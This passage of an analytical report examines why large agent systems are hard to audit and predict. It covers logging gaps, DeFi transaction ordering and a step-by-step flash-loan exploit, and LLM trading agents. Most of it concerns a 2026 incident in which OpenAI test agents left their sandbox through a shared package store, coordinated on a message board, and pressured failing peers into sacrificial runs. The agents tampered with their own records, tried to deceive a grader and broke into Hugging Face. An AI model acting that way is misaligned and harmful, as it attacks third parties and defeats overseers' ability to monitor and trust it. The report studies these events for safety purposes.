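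*Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviews 90 studies of the records that agents leave. It compares logging methods by what they capture, such as messages between agents, tool inputs and results, and permissions. It counts a method as recording reasoning only if the method captures reasoning that the agent explicitly stated, such as a plan. A log can therefore list every action without showing why the agent chose it. Wang and colleagues conclude that even detailed logs may not provide enough evidence for the claims people base on them.

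A full record of what an agent's tools returned can also be misleading. *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* (2026) reports that the software around a model discarded a third of all tool results while the model's context was 93% empty. The software deleted results according to their position, not their value. An investigator who found a warning in the tool log might conclude that the agent had ignored it, when the software had already removed it from the agent's context.

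Saved copies of agents have gaps too. *Agent libOS* (2026) describes a system that can save a group of agents with their messages, tools and pending actions. The copy leaves out tasks that are still running and the state of the outside providers the agents rely on. An agent restored from it could behave differently if a provider had changed something since the copy was made.

Even a perfect copy of an agent's context may contain outdated information about the world. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) divides each agent operation into three phases: reading shared memory, generating a response, and writing. If an agent reads a file, spends 40 seconds generating a new version and then saves it, it may overwrite a change that another agent made during that time. *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (2026) points out that a consistent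 snapshot can likewise contain a plan based on outdated assumptions.

### What better records cost

Synchronised clocks would solve several of these problems. Both banks' computers could record their balances at noon and list any payment that left before noon and arrived afterwards. Halpern and Moses showed that a shared clock makes common knowledge possible when delivery times are uncertain but limited. If every message carries the time it was sent and arrives within a second, it becomes common knowledge between both sides one second after that time. This does not help the generals, because their messages may never arrive.

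Real clocks drift apart. Lamport gives the error of a typical crystal clock as about one part in a million, or 0.09 seconds a day, so two clocks could differ by 0.17 seconds after a day. In 0.17 seconds, one of the programs that flooded Anthropic's job queue could have made five requests. Engineers can keep correcting the clocks, but this takes a steady exchange of messages and always leaves some error. The error matters if a message can arrive in less time than the difference between the clocks. If A's clock is fast, A could record 100 at its noon and then send the 10, which could reach B before B's noon. B would record 60, and the total would be 160 again.

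Another solution is an agreed log, which puts all commands in a single order, as a public ledger does. In Lamport's version, computers sort commands by the counter number each one carries and break ties by a fixed rule. They all carry out the same commands in the same order, so they all reach the same state. But a computer can't carry out a command until it knows that no earlier one is still on its way, so it has to hear from every other computer first, and a single failure stops the whole system. Other methods can survive some failures, but the computers still have to exchange messages to agree on each entry.

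An agreed log also covers only what people put into it. Lamport gives the example of someone who makes a request on one computer, then telephones a friend in another city, who makes a request on a different computer. The log may put the friend's request first because the phone call was not part of the system. Agents could cause the same error by communicating through a channel that the log does not cover. An investigator might then rule out the true cause of an action because the log placed it after the action.

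Another option is approximate knowledge, which most real systems rely on. If every message reaches everyone within a two-second window, all the participants can act within two seconds of one another. This leaves what Halpern and Moses call a "window of vulnerability", in which some participants have acted on a change that others have not yet heard about. In a database, for example, two sites may briefly hold different histories.

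The generals could accept a small risk instead. If each messenger has an even chance of getting through, A can send ten and attack whatever happens, while B attacks if at least one arrives. The chance that A attacks alone is 1 in 1,024, as long as each messenger's chance of getting through doesn't depend on what happens to the others. If they all take the same road and the enemy is watching it, the chance could be close to one half.

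An auditor can accept a margin of error too. If a bank's accounts hold a million in total, and no more than 1,000 moves or is in transit while the auditor reads them, the auditor's total will be wrong by at most 0.1%. That is accurate enough to judge whether the bank is solvent, but not to tell whether a particular payment of 10 arrived.

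## If every record were public, could the system's behaviour be predicted?

A public blockchain is a log that its participants agree on and anyone can read. It contains every account's balance and the code of every program that runs on it, so an auditor can read the exact state after each block of transactions. If lack of access were the only obstacle to prediction, a blockchain should be easy to predict.

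The programs are called smart contracts, and decentralised finance (DeFi) is trading, lending and other financial business done through them. *Clockwork Finance* (Babel, Daian and colleagues, 2021) estimated that DeFi contracts on the Ethereum blockchain held about $80 billion in August 2021. DeFi is highly composable because any contract can call any other without permission from the other's makers.

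Smart contracts have two unusual properties. They are deterministic, so the same transaction in the same state always has the same result. Their transactions are also atomic, so even when one involves many steps and contracts, either every step takes effect or none does.

### Why the order of trades matters

On many DeFi exchanges, people trade with a pool of two tokens instead of with one another. Suppose a pool holds 100 of token A and 100 of token B, and ignore fees. The contract keeps the product of the two amounts constant, here at 10,000:

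x × y = (x + Δx) × (y − Δy),

where a trader pays in Δx of A and receives Δy of B. If a trader pays 10 A, the pool then holds 110 A and must keep 10,000/110 = 90.91 B, so it pays out 9.09 B. If a second trader also pays 10 A, the pool holds 120 A, keeps 83.33 B and pays out 7.58 B. The two traders made the same request, but the second got 17% less. In the opposite order, they would have swapped results.

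Whoever puts the transactions in order can profit from this. That participant, traditionally called a miner, can also insert transactions. Suppose a miner sees a trader's request to exchange 10 A and exchanges 10 A of its own first. The miner gets 9.09 B and the trader gets 7.58 B. The miner then sells the 9.09 B back to the pool for 11.80 A, a profit of 1.80 A. All of this is public, and none of it breaks the contract's rules.

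Ten transactions can be ordered in 10 × 9 × 8 × … × 1 = 3,628,800 ways. Anyone can calculate the exact result of any one order, but until the miner chooses, nobody else knows which result to expect.

### A loss that no contract's designers intended

A flash loan is a loan that the borrower takes out and repays within one transaction. If the borrower can't repay, the blockchain cancels the whole transaction, including the loan. The lender therefore needs no collateral, and anyone can borrow as much as the lender's pool holds. *Attacking the DeFi Ecosystem with Flash Loans for Fun and Profit* (Qin, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) reports that the largest pool held over $1 billion in September 2020.

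On 18 February 2020, someone used a flash loan to take money from the lending platform bZx. A single transaction did the following:

1. It borrowed 7,500 ether (ETH, Ethereum's own currency) from bZx as a flash loan.
2. It spent 4,418 ETH on sUSD, a token meant to be worth one dollar. Purchases on two exchanges, Uniswap and Kyber, drove the price of one ETH there from 268 sUSD to below 109.
3. It deposited the 1.1 million sUSD at bZx as collateral for an ordinary loan. bZx took its prices from those same two exchanges, so it valued the sUSD at more than twice the usual price and lent 6,799 ETH.
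4. It repaid the flash loan and kept 2,381 ETH, worth about $635,000 by Qin and colleagues' figures.

At the usual price, the collateral was worth about 4,100 ETH, so bZx's lenders lost about 2,700 ETH. Yet every contract followed its code. The exchanges applied their pricing formulas, and bZx required collateral worth 150% of the loan at the price it read. The loss came from combining a lender that relied on an exchange's current price with a loan large enough to move that price.

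An attack on bZx three days earlier, which made about $350,000, is a less clear example because bZx's code included a check that should have stopped it but did not run properly. Later flash loan attacks were much larger. *Flashot* (2021) lists one that took $7.4 million in November 2020, and Verma's *Euler Finance Exploit Analysis* describes one that took over $190 million in March 2023.

Everything needed to foresee the bZx attack of 18 February was public. Qin and colleagues used the same records to work out the best amounts to borrow and spend, and found that the attacker could have made $1.1 million. The calculation took less than 13 milliseconds, but the researchers had to supply the sequence of steps. Thinking of that sequence, among all those the contracts allowed, was the difficult part.

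### What Clockwork Finance could calculate

Babel and colleagues wanted to find harmful combinations without having to think of them first. They built mathematical models of three exchanges and the lending platform MakerDAO. A program then searched the possible orders of transactions for the one that earned a miner the most. They call this maximum the miner-extractable value, or MEV, and use it to define when a new contract is safe to add. The contract composes with the existing ones if

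MEV after adding it ≤ (1 + ε) × MEV before,

where ε is a small number.

The team found that contracts which depend on one another seldom meet this condition. Even two copies of the same exchange can fail it, because a miner can buy a token from the pool where it is cheaper and sell it to the other. Whether contracts meet the condition can also depend on people's balances. For example, a contract that pays out on a bet when a pool's price passes some level is safe only while nobody can afford to push the price that far. A contract can also become unsafe when someone else deploys a new one, which the first contract's makers cannot prevent.

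The models of the exchanges reproduced the recorded balances exactly, using data that included 50 million trades. Once the order of transactions is known, prediction is essentially perfect. A search program also found profits that people had missed. In one case, a trader had made 76 ETH from price differences between exchanges, and the program found a way to make 123. In a random sample of blocks from 2021, miners could have gained $1.5 million just by reordering trades, which scales up to about $56 million a month.

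The program could try every order only for blocks with nine or fewer relevant transactions, because larger blocks had too many possible orders. For those, it tried 400,000 orders at random, which is 11% of the total for ten transactions and 1% for eleven. This limit mattered less because large blocks were rare. In tests on smaller blocks, trying 1% of the orders was enough to find 70% of the value in more than nine cases out of ten.

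The search also covered only contracts that someone had modelled, just as proofs about combined capabilities cover only the rules that someone has listed. The program could insert only the kinds of new transaction that the user had specified, and it could not invent a new contract.

A more basic limit is that the blockchain records what users have done, but not what they will do next. Suppose a transaction would earn a miner 1 ETH now but 10 ETH if another user later changes a certain contract. To decide whether to wait, the miner has to predict what that user will do. Babel and colleagues point out that finding the best long-term plan would require perfect knowledge of every other player's strategy.

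### When the traders are language models

Some of those players are now AI agents. In early 2026, the company DX Research Group ran a market for 21 days in which 3,505 agents traded 12 tokens with their users' real money. All the agents ran on the same model, Qwen3-235B, but each followed its own user's settings and instructions. *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) reports that on the third day 1,544 of the 3,454 active agents bought the same token within an hour. The agents could not message one another, but they all read the same market data, and each purchase raised the trading volume and momentum that later agents saw. The company also counted 3,878 times when at least ten agents sold the same token within ten minutes.

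The agents did not all act alike. Barton and colleagues stress that 92.9% of trades took place in five-minute periods when agents were both buying and selling the token. But this is a weak test of variety, because a period with 400 purchases and one sale would pass.

The team's follow-up, *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026), suggests that even an agent's complete prompt doesn't determine its next trade. The researchers recorded situations from a later group of trading agents and gave each situation to several models three times, requiring them to make a trade. Claude Fable 5 changed its choice in 35% of the situations, and two Qwen models in about 90% to 95%. The models choose partly at random, so an observer who had the prompt could at best work out how likely each trade was.

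### Systems without a shortcut

If nothing were left to chance and nobody outside the system could affect it, its present state would determine its future, but there might be no quick way to work that future out. Wolfram (1985), in *Undecidability and Intractability in Theoretical Physics*, observes that one can always calculate a physical system's behaviour by simulating every step, and calls a system computationally irreducible if no other method is drastically faster.

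The standard example is Rule 110, a row of cells that each contain 0 or 1. As Cook (2009) explains in *A Concrete View of Rule 110 Computation*, a 0 becomes 1 if the cell to its right is 1, and a 1 becomes 0 if both its neighbours are 1. All the cells update at once. A single 1 among zeros grows to the left, becoming 11, 111, 1101, 11111 and then 110001. Although the rule is simple, it can carry out any computation a computer can, given a suitable starting row.

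A computer that follows the rule needs up to t² updates to find the value of one cell after t steps. For a million steps, that is a trillion updates, or about 17 minutes at a billion a second. Many processors could update a whole row at once, but would still have to go through a million rows in turn. Neary and Woods (2006) proved in *P-completeness of Cellular Automaton Rule 110* that predicting the rule is P-complete. According to *The complexity of small universal Turing machines* (2011), even a very large number of processors could probably not cut the number of steps to a fixed power of the logarithm of t. When t is a million, the base-2 logarithm is about 20.

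*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) concludes that "even systems governed by just 8 simple rules can forbid shortcuts". P-completeness alone shows slightly less, because it doesn't rule out smaller shortcuts, such as a parallel method that takes 1,000 steps instead of a million. It also concerns only the hardest starting rows. Others are easy to predict, such as a row of zeros, which never changes.

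Agents that can write and run programs can carry out any computation, so some questions about them must be at least as hard as questions about programs in general. This is already true of a single agent with a computer, so it gives no reason to think that connecting agents makes them harder to predict. On Ethereum, it is harder to know which transactions people and agents will submit than to compute their effects. Ethereum limits the computation in each block, and Babel and colleagues' models worked through the roughly 100,000 transactions of the busiest pair of tokens in under two hours of computing time.

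A simulation is useful even when there is no quicker way to work out what the system will do. Developers can use it to test a change before making it, or to look for failures that nobody has imagined. A failure in one run shows that the model allows it, but no number of successful runs can rule it out. *Agentic Trading* (2026) recommends treating simulated markets as a source of hypotheses and stress cases, because the combined behaviour of many agents is difficult to predict.

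Simulating language-model agents can be expensive. In the naming game, researchers could replace the model with a table of 1,365 memory states, but a trading agent will rarely see the same prompt twice. The DX market made 7.5 million calls to its model. In the follow-up, one of the Qwen models handled 416 recorded situations for $8.25, or about two cents each. At that price, one rerun of the whole market would cost roughly $150,000, and estimating the chance of a rare event would take many reruns.

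### Asking a coarser question

People seldom need to know every detail of a system. Israeli and Goldenfeld (2004), in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, tested whether a summary of a system can be predictable when the details are not. They studied the 256 simplest rules of the same type as Rule 110. For each one, they grouped neighbouring cells into blocks, replaced every block with one symbol, and looked for a new rule that worked on the symbols alone. The new rule had to satisfy

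C(f^T(a)) = g(C(a)),

where a is any starting row, f^T means T steps of the original rule, C is the summary and g is the new rule. In other words, summarising the row and then applying the new rule must give the same result as running the original system and then summarising.

Rule 146, for example, produces patterns that look random. Israeli and Goldenfeld replaced each block of three cells with a 1 if all three cells were 1, and with a 0 otherwise. The shortened pattern follows a simple rule, under which a 1 survives only if both its neighbours are also 1. A run of ten 1s therefore loses one from each end at every step and is gone after five. Each of these steps covers three steps of Rule 146, so an observer can predict, without tracking individual cells, that a run of ten full blocks will be gone after 15 steps.

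They found summaries of this kind for 240 of the 256 rules. They could not tell whether the other 16 have none or the search needed more computing power. In a longer paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, they argue that such a summary almost always exists if the blocks are large enough.

This is the best reply to Wolfram's pessimism, but a predictable summary may be uninformative. Of the 256 rules, Rule 110 was the only one Israeli and Goldenfeld knew to be irreducible, and the only easily predictable summary they found for it is trivial. The pattern 01010 can appear in the starting row but never afterwards, so it is always correct to predict its absence from later rows. They also accept that what someone wants to know determines which details are redundant.

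We can apply the same test to a trading pool. Suppose the pool again starts with 100 A and 100 B, and ten traders use it. Five each put in 10 A, and the other five each take out 10 A and pay the necessary B. The pool ends with 100 of each token whatever order they trade in, so someone who wants only the final price can ignore the order.

Suppose a lending contract will make a bad loan if the pool ever holds 150 A, at which point a B costs 2.25 times as much as at the start. The pool reaches 150 A only if all five traders who put in A come first, which happens in 14,400 of the 3,628,800 possible orders, or one in 252. The totals are therefore not enough to predict whether the bad loan will be made. The low probability is not reassuring either, because a miner who would profit from the bad loan can choose one of those 14,400 orders every time.

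The later group of DX agents, which mostly traded with practice money at live prices, also showed some regular group patterns even though single choices were unstable. The agents' screen listed the three tokens that had gained the most, and they chose the third-ranked token 1.75 times as often as the fourth, which was not on the list. Their typical position was five times the size of their stake in both calm and wild markets. It was much harder to predict which positions the exchange would liquidate, meaning close because their losses had grown too large. This happened to 205 of 6,400 positions. A statistical model used to flag the riskiest tenth of positions caught only 57 of the 205, and about 91% of its warnings were false alarms.

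In agent populations, the easiest things to predict are probably averages and totals, such as the share of agents that choose an option or the load on a server over an hour. The mean-field model of the naming game suggests the same. Even these are less predictable if the agents make correlated mistakes, since Ross and colleagues found that part of the variation remains however many traders join. Such coarse descriptions are most likely to fail when the answer depends on one large trade, one well-connected agent or a threshold that the system briefly crosses. Relying on them is especially risky when someone can profit by making them fail.

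### What the public record leaves out

Composability does not have to reduce access to a system's records. In DeFi, people can combine contracts almost without restriction, and every participant can still read every contract's code and balances. This is possible because the contracts run on a shared public log, whereas most agents do not.

Even this log shows only what an account did, not who or what decided to do it. Yu, Zhao and Sui (2026), in *Paper Agents, Paper Gains*, examined ten projects that offered AI investment agents. Only three actively traded pooled funds. Four had public addresses, so anyone could follow their transactions, but the researchers could not verify whether an agent had acted by itself or a person had approved each trade. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) reports that none of the studies it reviewed records coordination between firms in a live market.

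DX Research Group had recorded each of its agents' settings, prompts, written reasoning and trades, but Barton and colleagues still could not isolate a single cause of the rush to buy one token. The agents shared a model, a prompt structure and a view of the market. Any of these could have amplified the rush, and a record of one run cannot separate their effects because all three were present at once.

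The company learned more about causes from experiments. Before the market opened, it moved the sentence "Every trade costs 2.3% in fees" from the eighth paragraph of the prompt to the first. The share of agents' reasoning that mentioned fees rose from 3% to 74%, though the model, wording and market were the same. An experiment could also test what caused the buying rush, for example by hiding other agents' purchases from half the agents.

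Better access did not make prices predictable either. In the follow-up, giving a model 770,000 tokens of context did not measurably improve its choice of trades, and none of the information sources the team tested helped agents predict which way prices would move. Publishing the records can make prices harder to predict. If traders could tell from the records that an asset would be worth more tomorrow, they would buy it today and its price would rise right away.

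## What did the 2026 Hugging Face incident show about a population of agents?

In July 2026, about 1,200 agents at OpenAI formed a population that nobody had planned, unlike the DX agents, which affected one another through a market that a company had built for them. About 700 of the OpenAI agents then attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

The fullest account comes from three outside investigators, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) appeared the same day, 26 August, with a technical report.

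### A package store that became a message board

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into a piece of software through a specific weakness and retrieve a secret string, called a flag, to prove it succeeded. Starting on 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, many of which ran for days. About 95% of the agents that later joined the attack ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is public. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities.

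Each agent was supposed to work alone and without internet access. But all the agents could install software from the same package store, which was not designed to keep users apart. They could see traces of what others had installed and leave text where others would find it. On 8 July, an agent began using the store this way, and when it concluded its task was impossible, it left a note asking for ideas. Three hours after that first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files.

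The store worked like the folder that the two salary agents shared. It was meant to connect agents to software, but as a side effect it also connected them to one another. OpenAI had not provided any channel for these agents to communicate, so an auditor who listed only the intended channels would have missed the store.

An earlier board had started in May, when an agent in a training run left a note in the store asking for a missing file. Other agents then began replying to notes like it. OpenAI accidentally wiped that board in early July when it rebuilt the store, which had crashed under heavy use by agents. Agents built a new one within about two days of the tests resuming. In its technical report, OpenAI suggests that the habit grew out of training in which models worked together through an approved tool. If so, clearing the messages could not have removed the habit.

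### Coordinators, rules and quarrels

The agent that started the board had little of its budget left, so it passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget. The newcomer became the main coordinator. It sent hundreds of assignments, about 10% of all those on the board while it was active. Agents that accepted them often handed parts to others. Wijk and colleagues picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that originated with this coordinator.

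*The Crowd in the Machine* (Simon, 2026) compares the agents with people who lose their usual means of communication in a disaster. Some agents gave directions and others accepted them. Simon calls this division of labour an emergent hierarchy because nobody had assigned the roles. The hierarchy was loose, and the record contains no evidence that a coordinator could enforce an order.

The agents also developed rules for sharing resources. An agent could claim to own a resource, ask the others to hold off, or veto a plan. In one case, the owner of a shared file stopped responding and the file disappeared. A teammate announced a countdown, waited for objections and then replaced the file. The owner thanked it when it came back. The rules worked less well when an agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan, received no reply and went ahead. Some agents ignored requests to pause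 and blocked one another's work.

Some conventions spread without a coordinator, as names did in the naming game. On 9 July an agent created a personal mailbox on the board, but nobody ever posted in it. About five hours later another agent, which apparently hadn't seen the first mailbox, had the same idea because the main message list had become too long. This time others copied it, and one of the later mailboxes collected 124 entries. Unlike a letter in the naming game, a mailbox has a practical advantage, but that wasn't enough to get the first one used.

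On 13 July an agent reported that it had accidentally posted under another agent's name and set off an unwanted action. Agents then began to sign important messages cryptographically, so that readers could check whether two messages came from the same key holder. At least 19 agents published keys, and the group sent 429 signed messages that day. At least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

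### Runs given up for the group

An agent's run ended when it submitted an answer, so an agent working alone could never find out how the system graded its work. In a group, one agent could submit an answer and arrange for information about the grading to reach the board afterwards. The main coordinator appointed recruiters to find agents that had nearly used up their budgets and persuade them to try this. After many failures, one run revealed the beginning of the command that started the grader.

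The group could also learn from runs that ended badly. One agent volunteered for an experiment that might crash its own machine and never reported back. Over the next ten minutes, others concluded that the damage was permanent and warned everyone not to repeat the test.

Some agents described such sacrifices as altruistic, but many of the volunteers believed that they had already failed and so had little to lose. Recruiters used this belief to pressure them. When one agent tried to delay an experiment it had promised to run, a recruiter told the agent that it could no longer score anyway and that the result would save hundreds of others. The agent appears to have then run the experiment.

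### A check that did not exist

The volunteers were wrong about their chances. Within hours of the first message, agents had found a way to work out the flag for any task without breaking into anything. They could have submitted these flags for full marks, because OpenAI's version of the test did not check how an agent had obtained its flag. They held back because they had read the published paper on ExploitGym and concluded that a grader would also read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had not used the intended weakness. They also thought that seeing the flag too early would count against them.

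Because of this mistake, agents spent days looking for ways to satisfy or deceive the imaginary check. Some tampered with records of their own actions, though the investigators found only small-scale tests of this. The agents turned to Hugging Face mainly hoping to learn how the grader worked. According to OpenAI, none of this improved their scores.

Simon explains why so many agents could agree on a false claim. They confirmed it to one another, but in the recorded exchanges none of them had observed the check. They were repeating what they had read in the paper or heard from another agent, so each confirmation added agreement but no evidence, as later choices do in a cascade. Signing messages could not help, because a signature shows only who made a claim. The agents' claim was also hard to test, since no agent saw its own grade.

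Simon concludes that a group can coordinate well, hold accurate beliefs or respect the limits of its task without doing the other two. These agents coordinated well enough to break into another company while being wrong about why they needed to.

### The attack and its sudden decline

On 10 July, an agent came across valid Hugging Face credentials that were publicly accessible online, and shared them with the others on the board. Early the next morning, the same agent found a way to extract data from the company's servers. After a second agent confirmed that the method worked, the share of agents taking part rose rapidly from about 20% to over 90%.

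That last figure covers 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, and Wijk and colleagues note that some may have joined only briefly. The figure is consistent with a total of about 700 attackers out of 1,200 agents, because many agents were not using the board at the time. By the afternoon of 11 July, about 60% of the messages and files on the board concerned the attack.

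Agents specialised in different parts of the intrusion, and several took charge of assigning the work. The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories. The Record reports that Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with its public models or datasets.

At about 1:30 a.m. on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment, including every central coordinator of the attack that investigators had identified. Activity against Hugging Face fell sharply, and the company shut out the remaining agents on 13 July.

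The decline may have happened because the group depended on its coordinators, because many ordinary members stopped at the same time as them, or because the attack had revealed nothing useful about the grader. The investigators do not know why the runs ended. They suspect that some outside process killed the runs, because the agents had not discussed many of their budgets running out at once.

The board was still there after most of its first users were gone. After 13 July, a later set of agents rediscovered it and adopted the first group's method of signing messages. The stubborn agents in the opinion experiments had a similarly lasting effect, but here the practice spread through a written record to agents that had never belonged to the first group.

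Wijk and colleagues judge that the group reached several milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. But by 13 July the group had not found a general way to fool the grader. The researchers also find it hard to say how much of the coordination helped the agents and how much distracted them.

### What each company could see

Hugging Face could see the attack but couldn't tell who was behind it. It recorded more than 17,000 events and tried to analyse them with leading AI models, but the models' safety filters blocked part of the work. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that the company's first public account, on 16 July, described an attack by an "autonomous AI agent". The later investigation counted about 700 agents.

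OpenAI had the agents' messages and reasoning on its systems but did not know about the attack. On 17 July, after reading Hugging Face's announcement, it contacted the company as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. Three days later, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials because an intruder had taken them, which is how the companies discovered that they were investigating the same incident. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI contributed to the 23-page account that Hugging Face published later that month.

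OpenAI had missed earlier warnings. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board. On 27 June, an alert led staff to ExploitGym agents using the package store to communicate, and the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. When the store crashed a week later, the leaders responsible for the response did not know that the board existed or why it mattered.

OpenAI estimates that the system it now uses to monitor agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This may be optimistic, because the company improved its monitors with hindsight. The evidence was on OpenAI's own computers, but nobody with the authority to act had put it together, so the main problem was clearly not a lack of access.

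### What the investigators could and could not learn

The outside investigators had far better access than most people who study a population of agents. OpenAI gave them about 1.2 million entries from the board and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. They estimate that these records covered slightly more than 90% of the agents' activity on the board between 7 and 13 July. But most of the transcripts were missing some activity, and agents had also communicated through a few other channels.

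Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. Even if the average were only one million, or about 750,000 words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need more than 30 years of full-time work to read them all. The investigators had six days on site. They relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to search the transcripts, and spent about $400,000 worth of free computing credits.

These assistants made errors that the investigators did not notice for some time, and often accepted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack, so the investigators could not rule out that it was misleading them. They checked its work where they could, but the messages made little sense without a lot of context. The investigators did not learn until their third visit that "PHASEONE", a word that appeared throughout the board, referred to an agent and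 not the first phase of a project.

The investigators could read what the agents had done, but they could not run new tests on the research model behind most of the activity, so they could not find out how the same agents would have behaved without the board. OpenAI was also allowed to remove confidential information from the report, though the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it.

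### Did the group make its members behave worse?

The group may have led its members to do things they would otherwise have avoided. Anderson thinks the public evidence suggests this, because agents gave their peers' participation as a reason to continue. OpenAI describes an agent that hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first went ahead as though it now had permission.

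Alternatively, agents already trying to cheat may have found one another. Anderson also raises this possibility, since an agent was unlikely to discover the board unless it was already looking for a way around its task. The 1,200 agents on the board were therefore not a random sample, and they would have been only 6% of the total even if OpenAI launched just 20,000.

OpenAI's figures show that this selection was strong. No model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board. If that percentage counts each task once, an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Agents that did more reasoning were also more likely to take part.

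These agents were not necessarily worse than the rest in any lasting way. Most ran on the same model, so the difference was probably their impossible tasks and large budgets. Another copy with the same task and budget might well have ended up on the board too.

There is also evidence that agents from OpenAI's training runs could misbehave alone. In May, an agent looking for a missing file searched Hugging Face with a user's exposed credentials, apparently without prompting from any other agent. OpenAI also found that a model's tendency to compromise computer systems during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with the software and instructions that ordinary ChatGPT users get.

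The high participation rate could mean that agents followed the crowd, or that copies of one model separately judged a promising new method worth trying. An AI analysis of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour found that 97 wanted information about the grader or access to it, while 25 mentioned an assignment or a division of labour and 21 mentioned helping their peers. This suggests that most had motives of their own, but the investigators did not check the classification in detail, and the agents' interest in the grader came partly from what they had read on the board. One agent wrote "task impossible, peers doing it", giving both kinds of reason for carrying on.

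Agents sometimes restrained each other. One that wanted to email the owner of a private dataset asked the board for consent, and another vetoed the plan as social engineering (manipulating people to gain access). The agent that objected had itself found the Hugging Face credentials and the first way into the company's servers. A few others refused to take part at all. But the investigators found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none of them did.

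On this evidence, selection largely explains which agents came to the board. Messages from other agents clearly affected what some of them did next, but nobody has measured how often this happened. The board also gave its members credentials and methods that few would have found alone. A group can therefore behave much worse than its members would separately, even if joining it doesn't change how willing they are to misbehave.

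### A replay that could separate the explanations

Simon suggests comparing populations with and without a shared record, to test whether the board served as a memory for the group. A similar experiment could measure how much the agents influenced one another. Researchers would restart copies of the agents from just before they first read the board, in a sealed network with an imitation of Hugging Face. They would then assign each copy at random to one of three versions:

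| Version | What the agent finds in the store |
|---|---|
| Empty | No messages |
| Information only | The credentials and technical discoveries, with no requests and no sign that others are attacking |
| Full board | Everything the original agents could read |

The main comparison is between the last two versions, because agents in both have the same means to attack. If many more attack with the full board, their peers' messages caused the increase. If the numbers are similar, having the means was enough. The empty version would show how many set out to attack without any help.

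The researchers could also show the full board to agents with solvable tasks, since these agents would rarely have found it by themselves. If they attacked too, that would mean the group can lead agents to cheat even when they have no reason to.

A replay with old messages would leave out live conversation, since a recorded agent cannot answer questions or press a newcomer to keep a promise. To include live interaction, researchers would have to run whole populations. Each population would then count as one observation because its members affect one another, and for the same reason the incident is a single observation, despite its 1,200 agents.

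OpenAI stopped all use of the research model on 25 July and restricted access to its weights (the numbers that determine how the model behaves), so only OpenAI could run this experiment with the original model. Others could try it with GPT-5.6 Sol, but only about 5% of the agents involved used that model. Restarting an agent from exactly the same state would also be difficult, because saved copies often leave out part of that state.

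### Groups that formed elsewhere

Agents at OpenAI had formed another unplanned group earlier in the year. Starting in May, agents assigned web research tasks found that they could edit a nearly abandoned German-language programming wiki. They made about 17,000 edits under more than 3,700 names, sharing answers and ways around their restrictions. When a moderator began deleting pages in alphabetical order, the agents made backup pages whose names began with "ZZZ".

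Simon sees a pattern in both cases that is familiar from crisis informatics, the study of how people use information and technology in disasters. When normal channels fail, people gather on whatever channel is left, invent rules for using it and help strangers even when doing so leaves them somewhat worse off. The comparison is better at describing the agents' behaviour than at explaining it. Simon accepts that the behaviour may come from training. Both groups also came from the same company, so they are not independent examples.

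The comparison does suggest why these groups achieved more than the agents on Moltbook, which had no pressing task in common. But a shared task is not enough. In Silo-Bench, a benchmark Simon cites, agents had to combine information that was split among them. They communicated actively, yet groups of 50 or more never solved the hardest tasks.

Models from other companies can also coordinate when testers do not intend it. Anderson describes a case the UK government's AI Security Institute reported in August 2026. During a cybersecurity test, Claude Mythos 5 pressured the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. Its agents used public code repositories to coordinate with agents in other runs of the test, and used accounts those agents had created. Anderson considers this less serious than the OpenAI case, and thinks these agents, too, may have been misbehaving before they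 found one another.

Coordination of this kind can also spoil the test. Suppose a tester runs one task 100 times to estimate how often a model succeeds, and the third run leaves its solution where later runs can read it. The results of the 97 later runs may then show only that agents can find and copy an answer.

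## What makes a large agent system easier to understand?

Before releasing a system, developers can compare a group of agents with similar agents working alone, which the investigators of the Hugging Face incident could not do. They can also keep better records of which agent did what, connect agents more loosely, and set rules for dealing with disputes. Some of these measures make a population safer without making it easier to understand.

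### Testing more than one group size

With one pair of words in the naming game, only groups of six or more Llama agents reversed their members' preference. A developer has to test several group sizes to find such effects. If the size doubles each time, from one agent to 1,024, the tests use 2,047 agents in total, about twice as many as the largest group alone. Tests with four and eight agents would have revealed the reversal, and a few more would have found the group size at which it begins.

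Chance affects small groups most, so each group size needs many runs. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) ran 7,150 groups of GPT-4.1 agents in a guessing game. Each agent proposed a whole number, and the numbers had to add up to a hidden target. The agents could not communicate, and after each round they learned only whether the total was too high or too low. Riedl tried every group size from 3 to 15 at eleven temperatures, with 50 groups for each combination.

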